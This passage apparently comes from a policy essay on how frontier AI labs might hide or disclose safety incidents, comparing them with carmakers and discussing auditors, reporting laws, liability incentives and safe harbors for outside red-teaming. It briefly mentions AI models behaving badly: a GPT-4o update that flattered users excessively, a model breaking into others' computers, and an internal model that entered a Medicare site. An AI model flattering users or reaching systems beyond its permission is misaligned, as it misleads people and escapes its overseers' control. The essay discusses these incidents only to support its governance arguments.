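Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* proposes instead that labs employ their own auditors, who would report to the board and be independent of senior management. They would know the company better than outsiders do and could get past some of its structural secrecy. But like the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator, they would be paid by the company they were checking. Outside evaluators embedded in a lab for years could also come to share the staff's habits, so the lab or regulator would need to rotate them from time to time.

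### How labs differ from carmakers

Most of the evidence on concealment comes from companies that make physical products. A carmaker that admits a fault may have to recall millions of vehicles, whereas a lab can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users excessively. Such a fix costs less than a recall, so a lab has less to gain by hiding the fault. But changing or withdrawing a model does not help once it has broken into somebody else's computers, or once the lab has published it for anyone to download.

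Labs also keep unusually full records of what their models do. Information Age reports that OpenAI was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents. Volkswagen had no equivalent archive of every test drive. Such records make detection more likely, because a breach that nobody noticed at the time can be found months later if the lab keeps the logs and someone searches them. None of the three state laws expressly requires a lab to preserve its test logs.

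Fast release cycles expose a problem sooner when millions of people start using a model within days. They also give a lab less time to leave a fault unresolved than the decade GM had. But an annual audit may cover models that the lab has already replaced, and a team that releases something every few months has more chances to accept a small departure from its standards.

Standards are also less settled for AI than for cars. Volkswagen's engineers knew the exact limit for nitrogen oxides, so they could not honestly think their cars complied. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. A lab can therefore honestly believe that a worrying result means little, and a prosecutor will find it hard to show otherwise. This makes normalized deviance more likely at a lab than at a carmaker, and a more convenient excuse.

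Many people join AI labs because they worry about what AI could do. In vignette studies, people with strong moral objections to an offence hardly considered what they could gain from it, so such employees may need little deterring. Some have resigned publicly or complained to the board. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, published a letter asking labs for an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and an independent organization. California's anonymous channel meets only part of that request, because the reports go to the lab itself.

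Strong convictions can also provide an excuse for concealment. An employee who believes the world is safer if his lab stays ahead of less careful ones may decide that an embarrassing disclosure would do more harm than good. If staff who object keep leaving, the remaining staff will be increasingly unlikely to object.

Founders or chief executives have more power at several labs than at most carmakers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. In principle this makes responsibility easier to assign, but it also leaves fewer people who can punish the person at the top. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make his removal last. It dismissed him in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.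 His departure had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, although many employees probably joined the threat out of loyalty or because they distrusted the board's unexplained decision. A law firm later concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

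### Would heavier liability stop labs from looking?

The main argument against heavier penalties is that they would punish the labs that look for problems. Suppose old logs contain ten incidents, each carrying a $100 million penalty and a 5% chance of coming to light if the lab does nothing. If the lab does not search, it can expect to pay $50 million. If it searches, finds all ten and reports them for half the penalty, it pays $500 million. The discount for reporting would have to exceed 95% for searching to cost less. Raising the penalty increases both sums in proportion, so not searching still costs less.

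Employees may respond to the same risk by writing less down, as some GM staff did at safety meetings. A researcher who expects a prosecutor to read his messages may describe an alarming result in bland terms or mention it only in conversation. This leaves a poorer record for colleagues to learn from and auditors to examine.

This is a strong objection to proposals like Weil's, which make a lab pay for the incident itself. It is weaker against the state laws, which mostly fine a lab for failing to report an incident, lying about it or breaking its own framework. A lab that finds an old incident and reports it on time usually hasn't broken a reporting rule. It may still face lawsuits and bad publicity, and its search could also reveal that it had ignored its framework.

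Even so, a law that punishes labs only for failing to report incidents they know about gives them a reason not to look for incidents. Legislators could penalize the failure to look by requiring labs to keep their logs for a fixed period, search them for certain kinds of event and let an auditor repeat part of the search. The European rules already allow fines for negligence, which might cover a lab that failed to run obvious tests, but the Commission would have to show which tests a careful lab would have run. It could more easily show that a careful lab would have searched its old logs, now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so, than that it would have discovered a danger nobody had thought of.

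Another way to find more incidents is to let outside researchers look for them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that labs promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. These researchers would depend less on an invitation from the lab, but they could test only released models, which would exclude the internal model that entered the Medicare site.

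Confidentiality can encourage labs to report more openly, and all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. But the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also directs the office that receives the reports to consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue the lab. A New York lab's lawyers will therefore probably want to read every report before it goes out. American pilots, by contrast, report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them.
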